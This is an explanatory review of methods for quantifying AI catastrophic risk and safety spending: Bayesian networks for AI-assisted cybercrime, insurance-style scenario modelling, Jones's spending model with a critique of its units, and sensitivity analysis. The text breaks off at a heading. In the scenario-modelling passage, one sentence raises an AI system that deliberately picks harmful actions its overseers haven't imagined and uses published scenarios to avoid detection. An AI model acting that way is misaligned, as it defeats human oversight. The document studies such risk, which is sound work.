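Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the team approached took part. They gave estimates before and after a discussion, but only for one scenario, in which criminals use ransomware to lock a small company's files and demand payment. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the team got estimates from Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds.

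A Bayesian network links the estimates. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable's probability distribution depends on the variables pointing to it. Here the arrows run from the benchmark scores to the steps of the attack and the other factors, and from there to the yearly damage, so changing a score also changes the estimates that depend on it.

The network also records how steps combine. If an attack needs both of two steps, their conditional probabilities multiply. If either of two independent methods is enough and the attacker can try both, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q), where p and q are the methods' individual probabilities of success. If using one method rules out the other, the model treats that case separately.

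The experts gave ranges as well as best guesses, and the team fitted a distribution to each answer. For counts and dollar amounts, the mean of that distribution is (a + 4m + b) ÷ 6, where m is the best guess and a and b are the fitted limits. With a best guess of 2 and limits of 1 and 15, the mean is 4, so a model that used only best guesses would set this factor at half its mean.

A computer then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculates the yearly damage. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of yearly damage. Drawing all the values in a run from the same expert preserves some of the dependence between them, since an expert who expects many attackers may also expect large losses.

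### The estimated increase in harm

With the best AI systems of late 2025, expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and the increase was largest for amateur phishing. Modeled damage rose significantly further when the AI system could solve every benchmark task. AI raised the number of attacks in some scenarios and their success rate or damage in others. Attempts per attacker were never the main reason expected damage changed.

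Expected damage fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The reason given in the language model's output was that current AI tools would hinder skilled attackers more than help them. Murray and colleagues found another cause, which was that the model's uncertainty ranges were often much narrower and more symmetric than the baseline ranges. In the example with limits of 1 and 15, lowering the upper limit to 4 cuts the mean from 4 to about 2.2, even though the best guess is still 2. Part of the apparent fall in risk may therefore come from overconfidence.

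In nearly every scenario, the distribution of total damage widened as the assumed AI system became more capable. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so knowing any one of them exactly would still leave the total uncertain. The human experts disagreed more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 100%. In their results for ransomware, at least three quarters of the simulated values were below the mean.

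Human and language-model estimates can be compared only for ransomware attacks on small companies. The language model's probabilities differed from the experts' by 6% on average and never by more than 15%, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, the gaps compound. If the estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% too low, the true total would be about 37 times the estimate. In the actual comparison, the experts' estimate of the increase in damage was in some cases more than ten times the language model's.

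Neither group was fully consistent. The language model sometimes estimated less risk from a system that could solve a harder task, even though it was told that the system could solve all the easier ones too. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently overlooking it, and another gave the same answer for every task. The language model's answers also varied less than the experts' did, which could mean that its five personas were too similar. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, because language models would be helping to estimate the danger of systems much like themselves.

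Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions and suggest using them for comparisons, such as which attacks to defend against first. The results are also incomplete for a cost-benefit analysis of catastrophic risk, because they cover only economic damage and nine narrow scenarios don't add up to the total risk from cybercrime. The experts' ranges reflect uncertainty about average damage and probably understate rare, enormous losses. However, the model also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't respond, which raises the estimates.

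Analysts can check a model of cybercrime against yearly losses. If the model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and losses barely change, something in the model is wrong. They can't check a model of human extinction this way.

### Applications in 2026

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to decide when a risk is high enough to require action. Jackson and colleagues, who compare this proposal with SaferAI's method, explain that the proposed network can include defensive measures and that crossing a threshold could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. But a standard Bayesian network can't show attackers and defenders repeatedly responding to each other, because its arrows can't form a loop. Large networks also need many estimates. A yes-or-no variable needs 8 probabilities if it depends on three other yes-or-no variables, and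 1,024 if it depends on ten.

Other applications concern biological weapons, which could cause losses much closer to a global catastrophe. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the yearly number of attacks by the probability of completing every step and by the expected casualties. It argues that even extensive help with planning and research may add little to the chance of success while the physical steps remain very hard. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a more worrying conclusion about ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins. It divides an attack into seven steps and argues that ESM3 could make four of them easier, in effect shortening the chain.

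The two arguments are compatible. Suppose two research steps each have a 50% chance of success and a physical step has a 0.1% chance. The probability of completing the whole chain is 0.025%. If AI made both research steps certain, that probability would rise to 0.1%, which is still small, but the expected loss would quadruple along with it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also warns that laboratory automation and automated DNA synthesis could remove some of the physical obstacles.

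Neither *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* nor the ESM3 paper estimates expected deaths. The first gives no values for the number of biological attacks or their casualties, and the second relies on subjective judgments of plausibility. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) rates AI's effect on the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism in words. For instance, it describes an increase in all three factors it considers, due to AI-enabled coordination, as a "realistic possibility". Such wording avoids false precision, but analysts can't use it to calculate an expected loss in dollars.

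Participants in the 2026 workshop largely agreed that the field needs several models with different structures instead of one. If the models give similar results, analysts can have more confidence in them, though a shared omission would affect them all. If the results differ, the comparison shows which assumptions matter most. Even when two models give different estimates of the dollar damage, both may show that one safety measure prevents more of it than another.

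### Events nobody has imagined

Jackson and colleagues describe many current models as lower bounds on risk, because each covers only a small part of what could go wrong. A Bayesian network can account for missing paths with a "leak" term, the probability that an event happens in some way the model doesn't describe. SaferAI's team set this term to zero for simplicity. Choosing a better value is difficult, because it has to cover events nobody has thought of.

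*Dark Speculation*, by the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and three colleagues, proposes to reduce this gap by imagining catastrophes systematically. It divides catastrophic events into those that have happened, those people have imagined, and those nobody has imagined yet. Writing a new scenario moves an event from the third group to the second, where someone can estimate its probability and cost.

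The mathematics comes from insurance. In a compound Poisson process, events arrive at random at a constant average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The total loss after t years is:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one event. If events arrive at a rate of λ per year and the average loss is ξ, the expected loss is λ × ξ per year. For a catastrophe that happens once in 50 years on average and costs $500 billion on average, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. The chance of at least one such event in ten years is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. In the simplest version of the model, where the loss from each event follows an exponential distribution, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is $100 billion, ten times the mean.

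If analysts use only historical data, they estimate λ by dividing the number of past events by the number of years observed, so an event that has never happened adds nothing to the expected loss.

In the proposed procedure, an agency writes a detailed scenario and sends it to insurance underwriters, who estimate how often such an event would happen and what it would cost. The agency adds their estimates to those for past events, publishes the result and writes another scenario. The US government already does something similar for terrorism. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the time of day and wind direction specified.

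Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers separate from the underwriters so that a frightening story doesn't automatically receive a high probability. The underwriters can judge a scenario almost impossible. This works only if they are less anxious than the writers, and Carpenter and colleagues concede that overanxious underwriters could make the estimates worse.

The paper's main result concerns an analyst who doesn't speculate systematically and takes account of only a fraction π of each imagined risk. Compared with the full procedure, this analyst's estimate of expected loss is wrong by:

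Bias = Σ (π − 1) × λ × ξ

The sum runs over all the imagined risks, and π is less than 1, so the bias is negative. If there are three imagined risks, each with an expected loss of $10 billion a year, and π is 30%, the estimate is $21 billion a year too low. The analyst also underestimates how much losses could vary. Speculation helps most in the early rounds and helps less if other analysts become better at spotting risks without it.

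This result follows almost directly from the assumptions, because someone who counts 30% of a list of losses will get a smaller total than someone who counts all of them. The model assumes that underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero, and it measures the bias against their estimates, not against the true risk. If underwriters consistently exaggerate rare disasters, the full procedure could produce a less accurate estimate than the analyst who ignores most of them. The scenarios also must not overlap, because including two versions of the same attack would count its losses twice.

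In the model, catastrophes occur independently and at a constant rate. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real events may cluster, for example when one successful attack reveals a weakness that others exploit, or when a power failure spreads to financial markets. They also consider an AI system that deliberately chooses harmful actions its overseers haven't imagined. Publishing scenarios could help such a system avoid detection, so they suggest keeping some secret.

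However many scenarios the agency writes, its estimate will leave out catastrophes that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have worked through a long list of scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate how much is still missing.

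## From a risk estimate to a spending figure

To get from an estimate of expected loss to a spending figure, an analyst also needs to know how much risk each further dollar removes, and at what point another dollar brings less than a dollar of benefit. Jones (2025) tries to answer both questions for the United States. Other studies address narrower questions, such as whether a particular package of measures would pay for itself, or how much a planner acting for all of humanity would give up to be safe.

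### Jones's model

Jones at first thought the question too open-ended for standard economics, but then approached it through a comparison with Covid-19. The pandemic posed a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid it. If AI poses at least as large a risk, a similar sacrifice might make sense. Jones sees little reason to think that 4% was the right amount for Covid, so he uses the comparison only to motivate a model.

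In the model, one typical person stands for the whole population and divides income between consumption and mitigation. After a period of T years, AI either kills everyone or stops being a threat. The person chooses the mitigation spending, x, that makes this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here c is the income left for consumption, and u(c) is the well-being it brings. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as spending x rises. V is the well-being from the rest of life if humanity survives, and β discounts it because it comes later.

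At the best level of spending, one more dollar does exactly as much good as harm. Economists call this the first-order condition:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the well-being lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones rearranges the condition into a form that is easier to fill with numbers:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

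The share of income spent on mitigation is s. Effectiveness is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Dividing a value of $10 million per life by annual US consumption of about $56,000 per person gives around 180 years.

Jones gets a rough lower bound by choosing small numbers for the other two factors. He supposes a risk of 1% and an effectiveness of at least 0.01, meaning that a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level. The product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, which puts mitigation spending at about 1.8% of GDP. The paper puts question marks after the effectiveness and risk figures but not after the 180.

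The full model replaces the fixed effectiveness with a curve. If R is total spending, measured in years of GDP, Jones's risk function is equivalent to:

δ = δ₀ × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^R]

The risk without any spending is δ₀. Spending can remove only a share φ of it, and one year's GDP would remove a share ξ of that removable part. At the baseline values, spending one year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending lowers it below 0.5%.

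| Input | Baseline | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Value of remaining life | 180 years of consumption | Official US values for small risks of death |
| Risk without mitigation (δ₀) | 1% | A cautious choice, given expert surveys |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 10 | Jones's reading of recent progress in AI |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | Assumed |
| Share of that part removed by one year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | Assumed |
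| Discount rate | About 1% a year | Convention |
| Rate at which extra consumption loses value (θ) | 2 | Convention |

Only the value of life is based on how people trade money against danger. The risk estimate summarizes beliefs, and the two inputs that describe what money can achieve, φ and ξ, are not based on any data. In his simulations, Jones lets ξ take any value from 0 to 0.99, which is nearly its full possible range.

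With the baseline inputs, the model's best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years. The risk would then be 0.67%.

### A mismatch in the units

This result fails a simple check of total cost against total benefit. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of income and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values the rest of life at about 120 years of consumption when the danger arrives. This is less than 180 because people will be ten years older and he discounts the future. One third of 1% of 120 years is 0.4 years, so people would be paying almost four times what the extra safety is worth to them.

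Comparing Jones's back-of-the-envelope figure with the full model supports the same warning. The first is 5–10% of income a year to remove the entire 1% risk, while in the full model people pay 15.8% a year to remove only a third of that risk.

The discrepancy arises because the calculation counts the cost of mitigation for one year but the benefit of ten years' spending. Putting both sides in the same units divides the benefit of each dollar by ten. The first dollar then returns about 42 cents and every later dollar returns less, so the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero. The rough lower bound also falls, to 1.8% of one year's output in total, or 0.18% a year for ten years, which is around $56 billion a year for the United States.

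The bound stays above zero because of the assumption that 1% more spending always cuts the risk by at least 0.01% of its level. On Jones's curve, the cut is smaller than that when spending is very low. So the spending figure is either $56 billion a year or zero, depending on which of two guesses about effectiveness is used, and neither guess is based on data.

The corrected model can still justify very large sums. If the risk is 5%, the median answer in the survey of AI researchers, and nothing else changes, the best amount to spend is about 8% of GDP a year. At a 1% risk, spending becomes worthwhile if spending one year's GDP would remove more than about four fifths of the removable risk instead of half. Jones's other cases and his simulations, including their average of 8% of GDP, use the same formula, so they also overstate the best amount.

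### What safety spending buys

Jones has since defended a smaller sum. In slides from August 2025, he calls it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion, a year. Over ten years, that would cost $1 trillion. At $10 million per life, the spending would have to prevent 100,000 American deaths on average to break even, which means lowering the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points, before discounting. Many people who work on AI risk would probably expect $1 trillion to achieve a reduction that small, but nobody has measured how any amount of safety spending changes the risk.

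The same slides present a calculation of what people would pay to avoid the risk, then describe it as incomplete and raise the question of how effective mitigation is. They end with possible strategies, each followed by a question mark: slowing down and investing in safety research, or focusing on narrow AI such as systems for medical research.

Two economists discussed the paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which published it. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, praises its boldness but questions the comparison with Covid, because people in the pandemic knew what they were giving up and which deaths they were trying to prevent. The danger from AI is more speculative, and it is less clear what the investment would be. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, finds it beyond dispute that society should invest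 significantly, given short timelines and experts' forecasts, but objects that Jones doesn't say who would spend the money. Each national government could pay in proportion to the size of its economy, but a government acting alone would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with everyone else.

Lashkari also doubts that safety spending can be separated from AI development. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how companies build AI or how fast, so their cost includes any benefits that are delayed or lost. Jones's model leaves out this cost because income doesn't depend on x. It also fixes one level of spending for the whole period. In practice, a government would learn about the danger as AI advanced and could adjust its spending each year.

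A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), an Effective Altruism Forum post about Jones's work, thought the post's summary left out how much risk reduction each dollar buys. The commenter also noted that many people in the field accuse others in it of making the danger worse. In Jones's risk function, spending can fail to lower the risk but can never raise it. If a program has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by 0.1 points and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount, it lowers the risk by only 0.02 points on average, a fifth of what its supporters would claim.

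The effect of much larger sums is hard to predict from present spending. DT Next's *Future-proofing* reports an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese that global spending on existential risk from AI was a little over $100 million in 2024. Growiec and Prettner cite a count of about 400 people working on AI alignment worldwide in 2022, though they expect that it has grown. Jones recommends spending at least 1% of US GDP, which is more than $310 billion, or over $750 million for each of those 400 people. The field couldn't use that much more money well all at once, so the first extra billion would probably achieve far more than the hundredth billion.

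Saeri and colleagues estimate how much safety measures would lower the risks, but their estimates don't fill this gap because they leave out the costs. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) starts from uncertainty about the productivity of safety work, which describes the problem more accurately than a single assumed curve does.

Jones told Gilson that he couldn't give an exact figure for spending, but that it was far larger than present spending. The corrected baseline does not support this claim, but the corrected lower bound does if an effectiveness of 0.01 is realistic, since $56 billion is more than 500 times the 2024 total.

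### A package of government measures

Spending 15.8% of GDP on AI risk would cost the United States about $4.9 trillion a year. Shulman and Thornley propose a package that allots at most $1 billion a year to AI safety and governance. They aim only to show that some particular measures are worth the money, so they don't need to estimate a curve relating spending to risk reduction or find the best amount to spend.

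The AI money would pay for research on making powerful systems do what people intend, on how those systems work internally, and on rules and institutions for developing them. It is a small part of the total spending. Shulman and Thornley itemize about $320 billion over ten years and round it up to $400 billion to be safe. Around $300 billion of the itemized costs is for pandemics, including $122 billion for a network to monitor wastewater and waterways for new pathogens.

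They also defend the pandemic measures with an argument that doesn't work for AI. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. A skeptic about unprecedented catastrophes can accept this argument because it relies on how often pandemics have occurred, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes.

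The calculation for the whole package is therefore weak evidence about the AI part. Its $646 billion benefit on the cautious inputs reflects the average return across the package. Suppose the first $300 billion lowers the risk by 0.09 percentage points and the last $100 billion by 0.01 points. The package still passes, but the last $100 billion buys only $65 billion of benefit, so the government would do better not to spend it. The decision about each measure depends on that measure's own return, called the marginal return. Shulman and Thornley note that the best measures in the package must have better benefit-cost ratios than the average. By the same reasoning, others must have worse ones.

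If reducing the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion of spending on AI risk pays for itself when it lowers that risk by about 0.0015 points, or one chance in 65,000. On Ord's estimate, the risk from AI is roughly 1% per decade, so the spending would have to remove about 1/700 of that risk. This is a much easier test than the one Jones's trillions of dollars in spending would have to pass. A reader can doubt nearly everything in the literature on AI risk and still think that $10 billion of competent research would pass.

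### Values from tournament forecasts

Governments can also estimate the value of a given reduction in risk, then compare it with the price of any proposed measure. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, a blog post that its author describes as unpolished and unchecked, does this with the superforecasters' median forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT).

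The superforecasters gave AI a 0.73% chance of killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050. The post assumes that exactly 10% die, which gives about 0.3 million expected deaths in the United States. Preventing 1% of them would save a little under 3,000 people. At $7 million per life and a 3% discount rate, and assuming all the deaths come at the end of the period, saving them is worth $8.4 billion today, or about $300 million for each year from 2022 to 2050.

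The post gives the value of cutting each risk by 1% of its size:

| Risk from AI by 2050 | Superforecasters' median | Value to the US | Value if every life counts at the US rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die | 0.73% | $8.4 billion | $217 billion |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 0.03% | $3.4 billion | $89 billion |

A 1% cut here means a fall from 0.73% to about 0.723%, which is a much smaller change than one percentage point. The method is the same as Shulman and Thornley's, and it gives similar values for the same change. Scaled up to a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of an event that kills five ninths of humanity, the $8.4 billion becomes about $640 billion, close to their $646 billion. (The lower discount rate and the longer wait almost cancel out.)

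The figures for catastrophe are lower bounds, because some of these events would kill far more than 10% of people. In the post's values for 2100, cutting the risk of extinction from AI is worth $10.5 billion to the United States, but cutting the risk of catastrophe is worth only $5.9 billion, even though every extinction is also a catastrophe. An analyst should therefore not read the catastrophe figure as the total value of safety.

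The choice of forecasters has a large effect too. With the domain experts' median of 5%, the same 1% cut would be worth about $58 billion to the United States.

These values don't depend on any assumption about what spending achieves, so they are more reliable but less complete than Jones's optimum. According to the post, suitable measures probably exist at these prices. One reader agreed but said they had never seen a calculation of this kind that justified an actual grant for reducing existential risk.

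### A planner who counts AI's benefits

In the studies so far, AI matters only as a source of danger. Growiec and Prettner imagine a planner who decides on humanity's behalf whether to allow AI that would take over economic decisions. Without it, the economy grows at 1.75% a year forever. With it, growth jumps to as much as 40%, but there is a probability p that the AI is hostile to human interests and everyone dies at once. They decline to estimate p and ask how high it could be before the planner refuses. The limit is:

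p = 1 − W₀ ÷ W₁

W₀ is humanity's total discounted well-being without the takeover, and W₁ is the total with a safe takeover. With a 3% discount rate, 30% growth and the paper's preferred degree of risk aversion, the limit is 0.28%. (One passage in the paper gives 0.0028%, but the table behind it gives 0.0028 as a fraction.) If the takeover were certain to lead to extinction eventually, the planner would accept it only if extinction came at least 196 years later.

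The limit is so low because of the scale on which the planner measures well-being. At the preferred degree of risk aversion, well-being at any moment is u = 2 × (1 − 1 ÷ √C), where C is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive. Well-being can therefore never exceed 2. Growiec and Prettner's results correspond to a current C of about 47,000, the figure one would get by entering yearly consumption in dollars and setting the minimum at one dollar. At that value, people today already have 99.5% of the highest possible well-being. Even unlimited wealth could add less than half a percent, so the planner would accept almost no risk to get it.

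This scale also implies that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. Lashkari uses the official value of a life to derive a much lower figure of $250,000 per year of life, or about six years of consumption. Matching that figure lowers C from 47,000 to 16 and puts people today at 75% of the maximum, and the planner then accepts a risk of up to about 16%. Growiec and Prettner vary the growth rate, the discount rate and the degree of risk aversion, and call their conclusions robust. The starting point matters at least as much as these parameters, and evidence on the value of life suggests that the planner would accept far more risk than theirs does.

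They next suppose that nobody can stop the development of AI, and ask what the planner would pay to make it safe. They switch to lower risk aversion, at which well-being has no upper limit and a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption, much closer to the official values. Suppose there is a 1% chance of immediate extinction and, if humanity escapes that, a 1% chance of extinction after 50 years. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove both risks, at every discount and growth rate they try. The figure is 25% with a 3% discount rate and 30% growth. It is 87.5% for removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

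These percentages aren't comparable with Jones's 15.8%. In Jones's model, people give up part of their present income for ten years. The planner's payments last forever, but they come out of an economy that doubles about every two and a half years. Giving up 25% of consumption in such an economy means always living as people would otherwise have lived about a year earlier. Most people would find that far easier than losing a quarter of what they have now.

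The percentages are also maximum payments for complete safety. Growiec and Prettner compare them with actual spending, which they put at close to zero percent of global output, and conclude that underinvestment is "colossal". That conclusion follows only if spending more can achieve complete safety.

### Why the figures differ

The studies calculate different quantities, and they also disagree about what to count.

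| Study | Quantity calculated | Whose lives count | AI's economic benefits | Effect of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Best yearly spending | Americans alive today | Left out | An assumed curve |
| Shulman and Thornley | Whether a fixed package pays | Americans | Left out | An assumed cut of 0.1 points |
| Tournament post | Value of a 1% cut in the risk | Americans, or everyone | Left out | None assumed |
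| Growiec and Prettner | Highest acceptable risk and price | All of humanity, present and future | Faster growth, up to 40% a year | Complete removal of the risk |

Valuing everyone in the world at the US rate multiplies the values in the tournament post by 26. This doesn't mean that the US government should spend 26 times as much, because it would be paying mostly for other countries' safety. Shulman and Thornley consider a $1 trillion measure that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious inputs, the measure would cost the United States more than it is worth to the country, but if a group of countries shared the cost, each would gain more than it paid.

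Counting a limited number of future people less than doubles the result in both Shulman and Thornley's analysis and Jones's. Shulman and Thornley calculate that 80% of the years of life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035 would belong to Americans who are already alive, so counting only those people reduces the $646 billion to $517 billion. Adding one future generation as large as the present one raises Jones's published baseline from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. Counting all possible future people equally would outweigh every other input. Shulman and Thornley reject that approach for government policy because it would justify extreme sacrifices that voters wouldn't accept, in return for tiny reductions in risk.

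Faster growth is a reason to accept more risk if the planner can refuse AI, but if AI is coming anyway, faster growth raises how much the planner will pay for safety. In Growiec and Prettner's example with 30% growth, the growth accounts for about half of what the planner stands to lose. Jones leaves this out and therefore calls his value of life conservative. Lashkari points out that catastrophes that kill nobody, such as an extreme concentration of economic and political power, are also left out. Including them would raise the value of safety in all four studies.

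No study in the table estimates the effect of spending from data. For the studies' other differences, an analyst can at least state whether the analysis counts only Americans or everyone, and whether it includes future people. Those are choices a government can make, but how well safety research works is a question of fact.

### Extinction risk and the discount rate

All these calculations treat the discount rate as independent of the risk. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, argue that extinction risk makes people discount the future more. A person who may not be alive next year has a reason to consume now. This reason is weaker for parents who care about their descendants, because their children will enjoy what they save. But extinction would kill the children too, so having them does not offset this risk.

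In the simplest version of Growiec and Prettner's model, the population is constant and people discount future benefits only because of the risk of extinction. A benefit t years away keeps (1 − M)^t of its value, where M is the yearly probability of extinction. If M is 0.1%, a benefit 50 years away keeps 95% of its value. If M is 1%, it keeps 61%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that greater danger weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it, and suggest this may help explain why societies spend so little on catastrophic risks.

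They allow one exception, which is that people can lower their discount rate if they believe a measure will lower the extinction risk. This exception is large because lowering the risk is the purpose of safety spending. The paradox still applies to a measure that works only temporarily. With a constant yearly risk of M, humanity survives for about 1 ÷ M more years on average. Eliminating the risk for one year adds M × (1 ÷ M) years, which is one year whether the risk is 1% or 0.01%. A higher risk makes that year of protection more likely to prevent extinction, but it shortens the expected future by the same factor.

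The problem is much smaller for analyses that count only people now alive, because these people have only a few decades left to live. If a 1% yearly risk of extinction continued after Jones's ten-year period, it would reduce the average person's remaining life expectancy from 30 years to about 26, which would lower the value of surviving the first danger by roughly 13%.

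## Ranges, simulation and sensitivity analysis

The 15.8% of GDP in Jones's baseline is a point estimate, and other defensible inputs would give a different figure. Sensitivity analysis changes the inputs and reruns the model to measure how much the result changes. Related methods vary all the inputs together, or work backwards from a decision to the inputs that would justify it. Jones's published results illustrate most of these methods, but his formula compares ten years of benefits with one year of costs, so the spending shares it produces are too high. Corrected figures appear below where the error changes the conclusion.

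### One input at a time

The analyst picks a baseline, then a low and a high value for each input. The model runs with one input at its low value and everything else at baseline, then with the same input at its high value, and so on down the list. Jones gets these results:

| Input | Low value | Best spending (share of GDP) | High value | Best spending (share of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without mitigation | 0.5% | 8.3% | 2% | 23.2% |
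| Share of the risk that money can remove | 20% | 5.9% | 80% | 20.8% |
| Value of a life | $5 million | 8.3% | $15 million | 20.2% |
| Share of that part removed by one year's GDP | 20% | 7.2% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Years until the danger arrives | 5 | 16.9% | 20 | 10.2% |

Counting one future generation gives the highest figure, 29.5%, so the full range is 5.9% to 29.5%.

A tornado diagram draws such results as horizontal bars, one for each input, with the widest at the top. In an example from the NRC's *Treatment of Uncertainty* (2017), a draft guide for staff of the US nuclear regulator, the baseline cost of a rule is $23.1 million. The top bar runs from $17.3 million to $28.9 million, while the bottom one spans about $2 million. An analyst with limited time would work on the top input rather than the bottom one.

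The order of the bars depends on the ranges as much as on the model. When Jones halves and doubles the risk, the result moves by 14.9 percentage points, the same as when he varies the removable share. If he had varied the risk from 0.1% to 5%, which is still narrower than the disagreement among experts, its bar would run from zero to about 33% of GDP. Bars are comparable only if each range covers the same probability, such as 90%.

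The bar for effectiveness has a different problem, because both of its ends lie below the 15.8% baseline. Spending is a poor investment if a year's GDP removes little of the risk, and a small amount is enough if it removes most of it. A diagram that only joined the two ends would show a bar from 7.2% to 12.5%, which leaves out the baseline.

Changing one input at a time also can't show what happens when several are wrong at once. No case in Jones's table falls below 5.9%, but his formula gives zero if two values from that table are combined: a risk of 0.5%, and money being able to remove only 20% of it.

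### When the best amount is zero

Jones derives a condition under which spending nothing is optimal. Since each dollar removes less risk than the one before, he only has to check whether the first dollar is worth spending.

Spending a share x of income for T years buys T × x years of GDP, which is the R in Jones's risk function. At x = 0, the risk falls at a rate of T × [−ln(1 − ξ)] × φ × δ₀, where δ₀ is the risk without spending, φ the share that money can remove and ξ the part of that share removed by one year's GDP. Multiplying by the value of surviving, measured in years of consumption, gives the benefit of the first dollar per dollar of consumption lost. Spending nothing is best when:

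T × [−ln(1 − ξ)] × φ × δ₀ × value of surviving < 1

At the baseline, the left side is 10 × 0.693 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122, or about 4.2. Jones simplifies the condition by replacing −ln(1 − ξ) with ξ and combining the last three terms into a willingness to pay (WTP) of 0.6 years of income:

ξ × T × WTP < 1

This gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Dividing either φ or ξ by five lowers the result to 0.6, and the best amount becomes zero. A baseline risk of 0.1% has the same effect.

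The simplified condition is less reliable near the threshold. If φ were 3.5 times smaller, the simplified condition would give 0.86, which implies no spending, while the exact condition would give 1.2 and optimal spending of about 2% of GDP.

The factor T is where the mismatch in units enters. Without it, the exact left side is only 0.42 at the baseline.

### Ten million simulations

Monte Carlo simulation changes all the inputs at once, by drawing each from a probability distribution and rerunning the model many times, as SaferAI's team did for cybercrime. Jones did this 10 million times, drawing the risk from 0% to 2%, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million and T from 5 to 20 years. He then repeated the exercise with two changes, made separately:

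| | Main version | One future generation counted | Risk drawn from 0% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the best spending shares | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs in which zero is best | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Runs in which at least 1% of GDP is best | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

Fewer than 2% of the runs in the main version fall between zero and 1% of GDP. In this model, once the first dollar is clearly worth spending, several percent of GDP usually is too. So a government would mainly need to know which side of the threshold it is on.

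With the units corrected, applying the condition to Jones's distributions makes zero the best amount in about 85% of runs in the main version, and in about half when the risk can be as high as 10%.

With 10 million runs, the sampling error in the 33.1% figure is under 0.02 percentage points. But raising the upper limit on the risk from 2% to 10% lowers the figure by 20 points. More runs reduce only the sampling error. They can't make up for poorly justified distributions, a criticism the economist Robert Pindyck has made of climate policy simulations.

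### What the uniform distributions assume

Jones draws every input from a uniform distribution, in which all values between two limits are equally likely. This choice builds in strong assumptions, though it may look like a neutral way to express ignorance. It rules out a risk of 2.1% and gives a risk below 0.1% a probability of only 5%, so an estimate of one in ten thousand gets almost no weight.

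Experts disagree about the risk by factors of ten and more, so an analyst could just as reasonably replace the uniform distribution with a log-uniform one, which gives every doubling of the risk the same probability. Between 0.01% and 2%, the log-uniform distribution has a mean of 0.38% instead of 1%. With the other inputs at baseline, optimal spending under Jones's published formula is zero when the risk is below about 0.24%. The probability that the risk is that low is 12% under the uniform distribution and 60% under the log-uniform one.

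Uniform draws for φ and ξ also give no weight to spending having no effect at all. They make a world where almost all the risk can be removed at least as likely as one where half of it can.

The simulation also draws each input independently, as most models of AI risk do. But whatever makes advanced systems dangerous may also make them hard to fix. With independent draws, the removable risk φ × δ₀ averages 0.5%. If the highest risks always came with the lowest removable shares, the average would be 0.33%, and the expected benefit of spending would fall by a third.

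*Addressing Uncertainty in Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Baxter, Raich and Dillon-Merrill, 2021), written for HHS, describes an analyst who has good distributions for minor cost items but none for the major ones. Simulating only the minor items would give a false sense of precision, since the range would leave out the main source of uncertainty. Jones does vary the effectiveness of spending, his most uncertain input, but keeps the shape of the curve the same in all 10 million runs.

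### Measuring interactions

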